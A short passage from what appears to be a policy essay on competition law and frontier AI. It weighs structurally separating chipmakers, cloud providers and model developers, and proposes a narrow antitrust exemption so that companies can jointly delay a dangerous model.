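The Vanderbilt proposal would go further and separate chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers, so that none could favour its own business. This would prevent conflicts of interest like Amazon's, but it might also cut off the investment that lets new laboratories afford chips. Competition law may stop four frontier developers from becoming one, but it is unlikely to create many more, because breaking up companies doesn't make training any cheaper.

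Laws against cartels can also obstruct safety, because companies that agree to slow down together may break them. Any exemption should be narrow, so that companies can agree to delay a dangerous model but not to fix prices or keep out newcomers.
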